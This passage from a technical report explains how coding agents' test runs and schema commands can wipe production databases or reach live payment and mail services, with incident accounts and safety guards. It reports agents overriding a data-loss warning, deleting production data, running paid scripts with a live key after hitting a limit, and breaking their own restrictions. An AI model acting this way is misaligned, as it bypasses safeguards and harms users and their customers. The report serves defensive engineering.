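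Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane created it to add and remove web domains, and complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Crane still seems partly right, because the only option Abdelwahab lists with permissions for particular actions is meant for third-party apps.

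Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, according to Crane, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Staff rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the deleted data, although Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, published before then, treats it as irretrievable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, on the Sunday after the Friday deletion. Railway had separate disaster backups at another site. It has since added to its API the 48-hour deletion delay that its dashboard already had.

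Someone whose tests erase a production database may not get a similar rescue. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told a customer whose volume was deleted the same way on April 13 that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Test suites normally erase tables through the database connection and leave the volume in place, so a delay on deleting volumes doesn't help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad was told that the safeguards in the PocketOS case didn't apply for this reason, and that Railway could do nothing without a backup.

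### Asking the server what it is

The server itself can supply better evidence than the string. This query changes nothing, and should run through the same settings and client library as the tests:

```sql
SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr(), system_identifier,
       to_timestamp(system_identifier >> 32) AS created
FROM pg_control_system();
```

It returns the database's name, the address at which the server accepted the connection, the server's unique system identifier and, worked out from that, roughly when someone created the server. Suppose a team calls its database `shop` everywhere and has also stored a marker, a row containing the word `test` or `production`, in each one. The answers might look like this:

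| Check | Test database in a container | Production, through the bastion tunnel | Production, through a pool on the database machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database name | `shop` | `shop` | `shop` |
| Server address | `172.18.0.2` | `10.0.4.7` | `127.0.0.1` |
| Server created | This week | 2019 | 2019 |
| Marker row | `test` | `production` | `production` |

The database name is useless here because it is the same everywhere. When names differ, `current_database()` is more reliable than the connection string. If a connection pool redirected a request for `shop_test` to `shop`, the function would return `shop`.

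The server address can be misleading. In the second column it reveals the tunnel, because a database on the laptop wouldn't have the address 10.0.4.7. In the third, the pool connects to the database from the same machine, so production returns the address most people associate with their own laptop. A tunnel that ends on the database machine can produce the same result. If the last step uses a local socket, the function returns no address, as Crunchy Data's *System Information Functions and Operators* explains. This can also happen with a database on the laptop.

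A tunnel doesn't change a PostgreSQL server's system identifier. RhodiumToad explained on a PostgreSQL mailing list that the number comes mostly from the time the server was created, and decoded 6659016342798875639 to February 17, 2019. If a developer started a test container this morning, a date like that is an alarming sign that the connection may lead to another server. According to EDB, the backup program Barman compares the identifiers from its two connections and reports an error if they lead to different servers. A test setup can instead stop if the identifier matches that of a known production server.

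But the identifier belongs to the whole server, so it can't distinguish `shop_test` from `shop` if both are on the same server. Physical replicas have the same identifier as the original because they start as copies of it, and a staging server restored from a copy of production's disk would too. So a match is a good reason to stop, but not proof that the database is live. The list of production identifiers also has to be updated whenever someone builds a new production server.

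The marker row is the only one of these checks that can identify a single database whatever its name, address or server. The team creates it once:

```sql
CREATE TABLE environment_marker (name text NOT NULL);
INSERT INTO environment_marker VALUES ('test');
```

Before erasing anything, the test setup reads the marker row and stops unless it contains exactly `test`. A missing table has to count as a failure, or the check will pass on a production database that nobody marked. Whoever creates the database should write the marker. If the test setup adds the marker automatically, it will eventually label production as a test database and erase it.

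A reset that drops every table also drops the marker. PostgreSQL can store a comment on the database itself, which survives this:

```sql
COMMENT ON DATABASE shop_test IS 'test';

SELECT shobj_description(oid, 'pg_database')
FROM pg_database WHERE datname = current_database();
```

Copying data can make a marker row wrong. If someone fills a staging database from production, its marker row will contain `production`, which only blocks the tests until someone corrects it. Copying in the other direction is dangerous because tests could then run against a production database marked `test`. Replit, for example, has let users start a production database with a copy of their development data, which would include any `test` marker. Replit suggests creating an order or account in the published app and then looking for it in the database, which avoids this problem. This check takes a person a minute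 or two and is worth doing before an agent's first test run on an unfamiliar project.

A pool can make even a correct marker unreliable. Crunchy Data explains that in transaction pooling, a common mode, a client keeps the same server connection for only one transaction. PgBouncer also allows several servers behind one database address. If a configuration mistake leaves those servers holding different databases, the check could read `test` from one and the deletion could run on another. Putting the check and the deletion in one transaction prevents this. PostgreSQL doesn't allow `DROP DATABASE` inside a transaction, so a suite that deletes and re-creates the whole database should connect directly to the server.

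## Test setup and cleanup that erase databases

Once a test run connects to a real database, the damage depends on how the test suite resets its data. Tests need a known starting state because data left by one test can make another fail. For example, a shop's test might create an order and check that the customer has exactly one. An order left over from yesterday would make the test fail even though the code is correct.

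Meiklejohn's *The Test Suite Was the Incident* describes this happening in Zabriskie, a social app for live-music fans that coding agents wrote almost entirely. One test signed up a shared test user for a show. A test of another feature expected its show to have exactly one attendee and began to fail because there were now two, although neither feature was broken.

Meiklejohn thinks agents do this because each session concerns a single feature, and the easiest way to make its test pass is to reuse existing users and records. That is one developer's experience. *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md* (Sundarani, 2026), a Prisma guide to writing standing instructions for agents, describes a similar problem with whole databases, in which an agent runs experiments against whatever `DATABASE_URL` it finds in `.env`, often that of a database the whole team shares.

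### Three ways to reset a database

In PostgreSQL, the three common methods look like this:

```sql
-- Rollback: undo whatever the test changed
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders (customer_id) VALUES (1);
ROLLBACK;

-- Truncation: empty the tables but keep them
TRUNCATE customers, orders CASCADE;

-- Rebuilding: remove everything, then run the migrations again
DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;
CREATE SCHEMA public;
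```

| Method | Speed | What it cannot test | What it destroys at the wrong address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Fastest | Anything that depends on a real commit | Usually nothing |
| Truncation | Slower, especially with many tables | Whether the migrations work | Every row in the tables it empties |
| Rebuilding | Slowest | How a migration treats existing data | The rows and the tables themselves |

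With rollback, the suite opens a transaction before each test and undoes it afterward. Other connections can't read the uncommitted rows, so rollback doesn't suit browser tests where the web server has its own connection. If the shop's code waits for the commit before sending a receipt, these tests also can't check that the receipt is sent.

Rollback is by far the safest cleanup method if tests are pointed at production by mistake. Even if the test process crashes, the database undoes the open transaction. But a test that updates a live order can make real customers wait until the test finishes, and a rollback can't unsend an email. In MySQL, a statement that changes a table's structure also commits the open transaction, so a test that runs one makes its earlier changes permanent.

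Rollback also undoes only changes made inside the transaction. Laravel's RefreshDatabase drops the tables before it opens a transaction. Before the first test, Rails fixtures normally delete existing rows too, but only in the tables they are about to fill. Anyone relying on a suite's transactions to protect existing data therefore also has to check what the suite does before opening them.

Truncation lets tests commit and use several connections. *Database Cleaner*, a Ruby library that resets databases between tests, offers both truncation and deletion, which removes rows with ordinary `DELETE` statements and is often faster when the tables are small. Either strategy erases real data if the tests connect to the wrong database. Adding `CASCADE` makes truncation more dangerous, because PostgreSQL then also empties every table that refers to the ones listed. In production, that may include tables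 that whoever wrote the test setup didn't know about.

A cleaning library may also miss data it should remove. makandra's *Use DatabaseCleaner with multiple test databases* warns that DatabaseCleaner cleans only an application's primary database unless the developer lists the others. If a second database isn't listed, its data stays from one test to the next. The second database also has its own address, which someone has to check separately.

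Rebuilding can take a long time in an old project. Zabriskie had more than 900 migrations, and building a database from them to save as a reusable copy took about 11 minutes. A full run of the automated checks had previously taken about 13 minutes. Many suites therefore rebuild once at the start and use rollback or truncation between tests. Rebuilding shows whether the migrations work on an empty database, but Sundarani points out that it can't reveal problems that depend on existing data, such as adding a required column to a table that already has rows.

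PostgreSQL offers some accidental protection against rebuilding a live database by dropping it. It rejects `DROP DATABASE` while other programs are connected, unless the command forces them to disconnect, and a live database nearly always has connections. But a command that drops the tables or schema inside the database only waits for any queries in progress and then goes ahead.

### Why stopping a failing run may be too late

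Suppose the shop's suite rebuilds its tables at the start, and a production address has found its way into the settings. The times here are illustrative:

| Time | What happens | Customers' records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent runs `pytest` | Intact |
| 1 second | The suite loads its settings and connects | Intact |
| 2 seconds | A fixture drops the tables | Gone |
| 3 to 20 seconds | Migrations create new, empty tables | Gone |
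| 21 seconds | The first test starts | Gone |
| 22 seconds | A test fails | Gone |
| 45 seconds | The run ends and the agent reads the output | Gone |

The drop is quick even when the tables are large, because PostgreSQL discards a table's files instead of deleting the rows one at a time. Someone who stops the run at the first failure is about 20 seconds too late to prevent it, and an agent that waits for the command to finish is even later.

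Stopping the run is still worthwhile, since the remaining tests may send messages or move on to a second database. However, pytest normally runs its remaining cleanup after Ctrl-C, so if a suite drops its tables at the end instead of the beginning, the interruption itself can trigger the deletion. Killing the process with `kill -9` skips the cleanup.

It is better to look for the erasing code beforehand. This command searches a project for common forms of it, and for some of the switches that turn off the guards described below:

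```
grep -rniE --exclude-dir=node_modules --exclude-dir=.git \
  'truncate|drop (table|schema|database)|migrate reset|accept-data-loss|force-reset|DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK|allow_remote_database_url' .
```

An empty result doesn't prove that the tests are safe, because helpers such as RefreshDatabase keep their SQL inside the framework, often in a folder that the project installs separately.

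### How a shadow database works

Schema tools, which manage changes to a database's structure, can erase data too. Prisma's, up to version 7, stores a project's migrations as a series of SQL files. Before it can write the next one, it has to know what structure the existing files produce, and it finds out by running them all in a disposable database called a shadow database. Mintlify hosts a description of Prisma's engine that gives the order:

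1. Connect to the shadow database, or create a temporary one.
2. Erase everything in it.
3. Apply all the existing migrations.
4. Read the structure that results.
5. Compare this with the structure the developer wants. The difference becomes the next migration.

Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, under a name of its own, and deletes it afterward, so step 2 erases nothing valuable. But Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that some hosting providers don't let programs create databases. With those providers, the developer has to create the shadow database by hand and put its address in the `shadowDatabaseUrl` setting. Step 2 then erases whatever is at that address.

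The same page warns developers not to give the shadow database and the main database the same address, because this might delete all their data. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, confirms that the tool erases data at the start of every run "with no prompt".

`prisma migrate diff` also needs a shadow database when it compares something with a folder of migrations. Elsewhere, a command named `diff` only reads, so a person asked to approve this one has little reason to expect it to delete anything.

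### The Supabase database of July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the best-known case to July 28, 2026. A developer was using Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to work on a personal website whose live database was hosted by Supabase. The fullest account is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), a Russian report based on the developer's Reddit post.

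The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent had a direct connection to the production database and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. It ran `prisma migrate diff` and supplied the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma erased the production database and began rebuilding it from the project's migrations folder, which was out of date.

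The reset erased all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools and 21 comparison configurations, along with its users, reviews and likes. The reset recreated the tables empty, except for those for blog posts and API keys, which it didn't recreate at all because the old migrations had never included them. A few minutes later the agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

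The developer had knowingly connected the agent to production and no test run was involved, so this wasn't a leak in the sense used here. But the same thing could happen during test setup. A project may compare its migrations with its schema before running the tests, and if that check fails because no shadow address is set, an agent could fill in the first database address it finds.

People make this mistake as well. Three customers of the hosting company Railway described the same accident on its forum within about three months, and none mentioned an agent. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps (2026) reported losing about nine months of a department's task records on the night of May 6. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) reported on May 22 that the command had dropped every table. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url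 mistake*, azarapersi described passing the production address in the command and losing every table in a database that served a live business. None of the three had a usable backup, and Railway told each that it couldn't restore the data.

Three posts on one company's forum show that people who know which database is live can still put its address in the wrong place. The posts aren't enough to tell how common the accident is, and an agent may have suggested any of the commands.

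This error is harder to make in newer versions of Prisma. Prisma's *diff* lists `--shadow-database-url` among the options that version 7 removed, which suggests that the agent in the July incident was using version 6 or earlier. Version 7 reads the shadow database's address from the project's configuration file, so nobody can paste a production address into the command by mistake. A wrong address in the file would still have the same effect, and it would apply to every later run.

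Version 8 has no shadow database. It stores a description of each version of the database's structure and compares two descriptions without connecting to anything. But many projects can't switch yet. Prisma's *How migrations work* states that version 8 doesn't support MySQL and that its SQLite support is experimental.

### The request that dropped 87 tables

The schema change mentioned earlier, which ended with 87 dropped tables, began as a request for a single field, according to Madden. The schema tool issued a warning, and the agent went ahead anyway. Madden explains that such error messages name the option that overrides them. One quoted message, for example, includes the advice to use `--accept-data-loss` to ignore warnings about data loss. An agent trying to get a command to succeed will tend to follow that advice.

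Madden credits the case to a user's report, number 36183 in Claude Code's public issue tracker, but retells it in only a few sentences, in a post promoting Prisma 8, and doesn't say which command dropped the tables. The retelling is reasonable evidence that an agent overrode a warning, but weaker evidence that the wording of the message was the cause.

### What the built-in guards stop

Several frameworks and schema tools have guards meant to prevent these accidents. The table shows how each guard handles a production address, a tunnel that makes a production database look local, and SQL that a project's own fixture sends.

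| Guard | Production address in `DATABASE_URL` | Production behind `localhost` | `TRUNCATE` in a fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails' stored label | Stops a rebuild | Stops a rebuild | Misses |
| Database Cleaner's address check | Stops | Misses | Misses, unless the library sends it |
| Django's separate test database | Live data survives | Live data survives | Live data normally survives |
| Prisma's consent rule | Stops certain commands | Stops certain commands | Misses |
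| Prisma 8's version marker | Stops some migrations | Stops some migrations | Misses |

Rails stores the name of an environment, such as `production`, in a table inside the database. It checks this name before it drops the database or reloads its structure. Code published by Ruby on Rails shows that Rails stops if the name belongs to a protected environment or differs from the current environment's name. According to BigBinary, Richard Schneeman of Heroku took up the problem after enough Heroku users had accidentally wiped their data.

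The label, like a marker row, still works when the connection goes through a tunnel. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a post on the Rails forum, suggested instead comparing the connection settings with those for production, which would avoid adding a table. That check would miss a production database reached through a tunnel, because the tunnel's address would differ from the one in the production settings.

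Rails runs the check as part of its own database tasks. If the structure is already up to date, a test run may skip those tasks and the check, while its fixtures still delete rows. The label can also become wrong, because Rails writes it whenever it runs migrations. If an agent runs `rails db:migrate` in test mode against production, Rails labels the live database `test`, and the next reset can go ahead.

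False alarms are another weakness. *We fix ActiveRecord::ProtectedEnvironmentError in the local environment* gives the example of a developer who copied a production backup to a laptop and then couldn't delete it because the copy still had its `production` label. The error message includes an instruction to rerun the command with `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1`. Someone who gets this error often may leave the variable set, and an agent can follow the instruction itself.

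Database Cleaner's safety check only looks at the database's address. The code shown on Code Climate reads `DATABASE_URL` and refuses to run if the host is remote. It accepts `localhost` and any name ending in `.local`, so a production database reached through a tunnel on `localhost` passes. The check also passes if the variable isn't set, even when another settings file contains a production address.

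It also rejects a harmless container named `db`, which may lead a developer to turn the check off with `allow_remote_database_url`. The library's list of allowed addresses, which blocks everything else, is a better choice.

**Django's separate test database.** If the settings name a database called `shop`, Django's test runner creates another one called `test_shop`, runs the tests there and deletes it. With a production address, the new database takes up resources on the production server, but the customers' records in `shop` survive. If the account isn't allowed to create databases, the run fails before any test starts. This is the strongest of the five guards for ordinary test runs, because it works even when nobody has noticed the wrong address.

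Django's use of a separate test database doesn't always protect real data. A developer can choose the test database's name, and could pick the name of a database that holds real data. If a database with that name already exists, Django prompts for confirmation before deleting it, but the `--noinput` option skips the prompt, and the pytest plugin for Django never shows it. Queries made while Python is still loading the code run before Django has switched to the test database. A test that opens its own connection, or calls a script that does, bypasses the switch.

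Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* introduced a consent rule for coding agents in August 2025. If Prisma detects that an agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini CLI has run `prisma migrate reset`, it refuses and tells the agent to get the user's explicit consent. Sundarani notes that it does this whichever database is the target. The rule therefore helps when nobody knows that the database address is wrong, but it also interrupts resets of disposable databases.

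The rule covers only some of Prisma's commands. Until July 2026, it applied to `prisma db push` with `--force-reset` but not with `--accept-data-loss`. Prisma (2026) extended the rule to the second flag that month, less than two weeks before the Supabase accident. Neither version would have helped there, because the agent ran `migrate diff`. The rule also doesn't stop a `DROP TABLE` sent through another program.

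It also relies on the agent's honesty. Prisma's *reset* explains that once the user agrees, the agent sets a variable named `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again. This procedure doesn't prove that a person was asked. Even a user who is asked may not know that the address leads to production. The agent is supposed to confirm whether the database is for development or production, but it could easily rely on the same misleading settings.

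Prisma 8 removes the reset command. It also stores a marker in each database that records the version of the database's structure. Each migration specifies the version it starts from and runs only on databases whose marker matches.

Madden writes that a migration will therefore not run if the .env file or connection string is wrong, but this holds only if the two databases' versions differ. Just after a release, the development and production databases usually have the same version, so a migration meant for one will run on the other. If it removes a column, that column's data is lost. The marker identifies a version of the database's structure, whereas Rails' label is at least meant to identify the environment.

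### Tool failure or careless access

Madden argues that such accidents "aren't really agent failures" and blames database tools, which for decades have offered commands that can destroy everything and left users to know when not to run them. Madden thinks more warnings won't help because agents override them, so the tool should not contain the dangerous command at all. Prisma sells such a tool, but the argument doesn't depend on Prisma. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that Jer Crane of PocketOS also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, since Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion.

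People usually blame these accidents on whoever gave the agent access. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Alexey Grigorev's agent used the infrastructure tool Terraform to destroy two websites and a database with two and a half years of records. Amazon helped restore the data within about a day. The article faults Grigorev for granting wide permissions and not restricting them in production, and he admitted relying too much on the agent. Antipov similarly blames the Supabase accident partly on giving an agent direct access to a live database without isolation or manual approval.

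The three Railway posts support Madden. The people who wrote them made the same error with no sign of a reckless agent, and a tool that asked before erasing a database full of records would probably have stopped it. But restricting access prevents more kinds of damage than redesigning one tool. If the agent has no credential that production accepts, `migrate diff`, a careless fixture and a hand-written `DROP TABLE` all fail. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the keys from connecting directly, and that "the real fix is to take the keys out of the loop entirely".

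The reply about access fits the July incident better than it fits a leak, because the developer in July chose to connect the agent to production. In a leak, the person who starts the tests typically doesn't know that a production password is in the terminal or in an old .env file. Safer tools matter most in that situation, because they can protect people who don't know there is anything to restrict.

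## Integration tests that call real services

An integration test that calls real services can delete a database table, send an email or charge a card. A backup can restore the table, but it can't recall the email or refund the payment.

On the evening of June 17, 2021, HBO Max subscribers received an email with the subject line "Integration Test Email #1" and the body text "This template is used by integration tests only." A Next TV writer got one at 5:43 p.m. Pacific time (*HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern*). About an hour later, according to the Washington Examiner, the company tweeted that an intern had mistakenly sent an empty test email to part of its mailing list. KSAT's *Yes, it was the intern* (2021) reports that some subscribers suspected a marketing campaign for a new show. The company didn't explain in its tweet how the message got out, so an automated test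 may have sent it, or a person may have picked the wrong list.

### How a test reaches a real service

The simplest cause is a live key in the settings. Payment providers usually issue a test key and a live key, and the same code works with either. Stripe's ordinary secret keys, for example, start with `sk_test_` or `sk_live_`. If the online shop's tests load the live key from a .env file or the terminal, the checkout test can charge real cards.

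A test key affects only the provider that issued it, so a shop's tests can use a Stripe test key and still email real customers through a separate mail service. Chat programs such as Slack can be riskier, because a test needs only a web address called a webhook to post to a channel, and that address may be in the settings.

A mock can also miss the call it should replace. In Python, a test has to replace a function under the name that the calling code uses:

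```python
# checkout.py
from mailer import send_receipt

# test_checkout.py, which has already imported checkout
patch("mailer.send_receipt")     # checkout still sends real mail
patch("checkout.send_receipt")   # checkout uses the mock
```

The import line gives `checkout` its own reference to the real function. Replacing the original in `mailer` afterward doesn't change that reference. The test can still pass, because the real function works.

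Agents sometimes leave out a mock. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the mocks from 165 sets of Java and Python tests and had three coding agents write them again. On average, the agents reproduced 74% of the original mock objects in Java and 77% in Python. Some of the gap may come from tasks the agents didn't finish in time, and a different choice of mock isn't always wrong. The agents worked without network access, so a missing mock could do no harm, but in an ordinary project, the code would call the real service without the mock.

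Background workers cause leaks that are harder to notice. Many applications send mail through a worker, a separate program that takes jobs from a queue, so that customers don't have to wait. A mock exists only inside the test process, so if a test puts a receipt job in a real queue, a worker left running in another terminal can take the job and send the message with its own key.

A shared queue is worse. Suppose the test creates order 1 in a disposable database but puts the receipt job in the production queue. A production worker takes the job, looks up order 1 in the production database and emails the real customer who placed it. This can happen even if the test process has no mail key. Rolling back the test's transaction usually won't remove the job, because most queues are separate from the database.

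Some services have no test mode. For example, a shop's developer may have to test bookings with a delivery company through the shop's normal account. Each test then books a real pickup, which stays booked if the run crashes before the cleanup step cancels it.

### Effects that remain after a restore

Outside services keep their own records. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Stripe's payment histories could help PocketOS rebuild its lost bookings. Because these records are separate, restoring the shop's database doesn't reverse a charge that a test made, and it may remove the matching order, leaving a payment that nobody can explain. A refund returns the money but puts a second transaction on the customer's statement.

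Restoring a backup can also lead to duplicate messages. If the shop sent a customer a receipt after the backup was made, the restored order has no record of it, and a worker may send another.

### Thirty runs of one checkout test

Suppose the shop's checkout code is meant to try a payment up to three times in case the connection fails, then send one receipt. Because of a bug, it doesn't stop after a successful payment, so it always makes three attempts. An agent fixing something else runs the whole suite 30 times, and each run includes one checkout for $20. The checkout test only checks that the payment succeeded, so it passes every time.

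These figures are illustrative:

| Setup | Requests to the payment provider | Real charges | Emails delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working mocks for payments and mail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test keys for payments and mail | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial mock: payments only, with a live mail key | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Live keys for payments and mail | 90 | 90 ($1,800) | 30 |

The test-key row applies when the mail provider's test mode delivers nothing. The bottom row applies when the test uses a real saved card, perhaps because someone filled the test database from production. Live payment accounts normally reject the card numbers that providers publish for testing.

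Test emails reach people only if the addresses are real. Invented addresses at `example.com` are safe because internet standards reserve that domain, but `test@gmail.com` may belong to someone.

Many payment providers accept an idempotency key, a value that marks repeated requests as the same payment. If the code sent the same key with all three attempts at a payment, the live total would fall from 90 charges to 30.

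Counting the calls would expose the bug on the first run. Ning and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which a mock bank times out once and then approves the payment. Correct code calls the bank twice and faulty code calls it three times, but both report success, so only a check on the number of calls catches the fault. The same kind of check would show that the shop's mail mock had missed its target, because its count would be zero, but the first real email would already have been sent.

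### Few documented cases

No published account appears to clearly show a coding agent's test run emailing a real customer or charging a real card. The closest is complaint 51494 in Claude Code's public issue tracker. Agarwal's *Claude Code's memory is theater* reports that over five days the agent broke its own restrictions and accidentally started a production loop that repeatedly emailed a real customer. This account is second-hand and does not describe a test suite.

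*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes a large image and video analysis job divided among ten Codex sessions in July 2026. One session reached its subscription limit and wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with the live key in the application's .env file. The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day and cost about $453. The account had a $600 spending limit, but the month's bill came to $812.47. The charges appeared on the billing page but not in Codex's request log, because separate Python processes had made the calls. These scripts weren't tests, but the bill suggests that a spending limit may not stop a test that uses a live key.

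Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident in which Claude, working in another kind of test environment, uploaded a malicious package to a real public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded it.

Few such leaks have been documented, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare. A company has little reason to announce that a test emailed a few customers, and the customers may have deleted the message.

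### What can replace the real service

| Substitute | What it can verify | What it can't verify | How a leak can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock | The shop's own logic, including rare failures and the number of calls | Whether the real service behaves like the mock | The mock misses a call |
| Recorded responses | How the code handles answers the service once gave | Whether the service has changed since | Someone makes or renews a recording |
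| Local imitation | Network code and message format, including in background workers | The provider's own rules, such as fraud checks | A program still has the real address |
| Provider test account | Real requests, credentials and many of the provider's rules | Whether money moves or mail arrives | Someone uses a live key by mistake |

Mocks can accept calls that the real component would reject. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) gives the example of an XML writer that fails unless the program sets a name before starting an object. A mock can ignore this requirement, so a test may pass with the calls in the wrong order. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a test that mocks every interacting component reveals little about how they work together.

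**Recorded responses** come from the real service, so someone must be able to call it at least once. A recording library saves the responses and replays them in later runs. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which 83% of tests with mocks existed because the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. They conclude that recording is impossible in most realistic cases. That conclusion is too strong, because a service that is hard to set up may still allow one recording.

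Tests that use recorded responses can also reach real services. VCR, a recording library for Ruby, makes real calls by default if the recording file doesn't exist. If an agent deletes an outdated recording to fix a failing test, the next run will contact the real service. VCR's `:none` mode prevents this.

**Local imitations** are programs that accept the same requests as the real service. Mailpit, for example, is a test mail server that displays messages on a web page and, by default, delivers none of them. It also receives mail from background workers if their settings contain its address.

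**Provider test accounts** come closest to the real service. Currents, a testing company, lists wrong credentials, redirects and unusual provider behavior among the problems they catch. But tests that use them are slower, can't run offline, and depend on the provider's uptime and request limits. Stripe's documentation, as relayed in DX Audit's *Full Transcript*, says that its sandbox transactions "move no funds" and that developers must test with test keys. Stripe also gave test keys to the agents in its own benchmark of 11 coding environments, which suggests it considers them sufficient for building and checking a payment system.

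Records in a test account can accumulate. DX Audit's *Agent Usability Test* found that Stripe's API has no way to remove payments and charges completely, even in test mode. The 30 checkout runs would leave 90 test charges behind, and a test that expects an empty account would then fail.

It is worth making the test setup reject a live key. If the shop keeps its key in `shop/settings.py`, the project's top-level `conftest.py` can contain this:

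```python
import pytest
from shop.settings import STRIPE_KEY

def pytest_sessionstart(session):
    if not STRIPE_KEY.startswith("sk_test_"):
        pytest.exit("The payment key is not a test key", returncode=1)
```

The check runs before any test and uses the same value the shop's code will use. It doesn't cover a background worker, which may have different settings.

### How often agents add mocks

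In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of code changes) from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects that contained files or folders for coding agents. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author details named one. They then searched the changed test files for new names containing words such as `mock`, `stub` or `fake`.

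Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of other commits (40,966 of 158,326). The gap was smaller within individual projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agent commits and 28% for other commits. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference by the study's measure of effect size.

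Some of the remaining gap may exist because agents write more new tests, which are more likely than edited ones to need new mocks. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. It found that those with agent involvement added tests more often and modified existing tests less often than others of the same size in the same project.

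Milanese and colleagues also compared individual new tests of the same length within the same project. The odds that a test from an agent-supported pull request created a mock were 0.85 times those for other tests, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.61 to 1.19, so there was no clear difference. The count leaves out mocks that Java developers declare once for a whole group of tests, and habits in Java may differ from those in the other three languages.

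Agents seem to add mocks more often, but it isn't clear that they use more mocks per test. Neither study judged whether particular mocks were unnecessary, so over-mocking remains unproven.

### Rules for and against mocks

Tests can pass even when their mocks are poor. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, almost every set of mocks that an agent completed passed its tests, but on average the agents reproduced only 53% of the original checks on calls in Java and 42% in Python. Without a check on calls, the shop's tests would miss the triple charge.

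Some developers respond by banning mocks. Hora and Robbes quote the agent instructions of browser-use, an open-source project: "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" The only exception is the language model. The agent instructions of Home Assistant, a home automation project, say nearly the opposite, "Mock external APIs". Most projects seem to give no guidance on mocks. In October 2025, a GitHub search found about 112,000 `CLAUDE.md` files, which hold instructions for Claude Code, and only about 13,000 of them mentioned mocks.

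A ban on mocks is reasonable for objects inside the program, but it means a checkout test has to call the payment provider. If the only key in the .env file is live, an agent that follows the rule may charge a real card.

The shop can avoid most of this dilemma by treating its own components differently from other companies' services. SkillsMP's *testing-guidelines*, a set of instructions for agents, favors integration tests but requires mocks for all third-party network services, with test data based on real examples. The shop can run its own database and queue in disposable containers, so its tests can use real ones. The agent's frequent runs should use substitutes for payments, mail and chat. A smaller set of tests can use provider test accounts before each release to catch what the substitutes miss. The shop's instructions to its agent might read:

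```
Use the real database and queue in the test containers.
Replace payments, mail and chat with the fakes in tests/fakes.
Do not remove a fake or change a key to make a test pass. Ask first.
```

An agent can still overlook an instruction, so its test environment shouldn't contain live keys. Blocking outbound connections as well would make any unmocked call fail instead of, say, sending an email.

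## What the agent can and cannot see of its surroundings

An agent can follow every instruction about production systems and still damage them if it doesn't know that a test run reaches them. The agent learns about a run from text: the files it has opened, the command it typed, the command's output, and the exit code. It has to infer the rest or run another check.

| Question | What the agent sees | What it doesn't see |
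|---|---|---|
| Which settings apply? | The settings files it has opened | Values from the terminal, another file or a cached copy that override them |
| Where did the run connect? | An address, if a file or message happens to show one | The connections the test process opened, and the machine behind each address |
| What changed? | Which tests passed, and the exit code | Rows that a fixture deleted, jobs left in a queue, messages sent |
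| Who else uses the system? | Usually nothing | Customers, colleagues and other programs |
| What does the sandbox restrict? | A description in its instructions, and an error when the sandbox blocks something | Programs outside the sandbox that do work for the tests |

A sandbox typically restricts the agent's commands and the programs they start, but not programs that were already running, such as Docker. If a test uses Docker to start a container, the container may be able to use the network even though the test can't. The agent sees a passing test whether or not the container used the network. When a connection fails, the error may not show whether the sandbox blocked it or the database was switched off.

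Test runners hide information too. Pytest normally shows text printed during a test only if that test fails. If a fixture prints the database's address, the agent won't see it when every test passes.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents on simulated command output. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model write the user messages and tool output that followed. They continued each session in three scenarios with each of three models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent wrote something suggesting it suspected a test in only five of the 900 continuations. This suggests that agents usually accept plausible output as real, although an agent may have doubts that it doesn't write down, and nobody asked these agents about a database.

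### Two runs with the same test results

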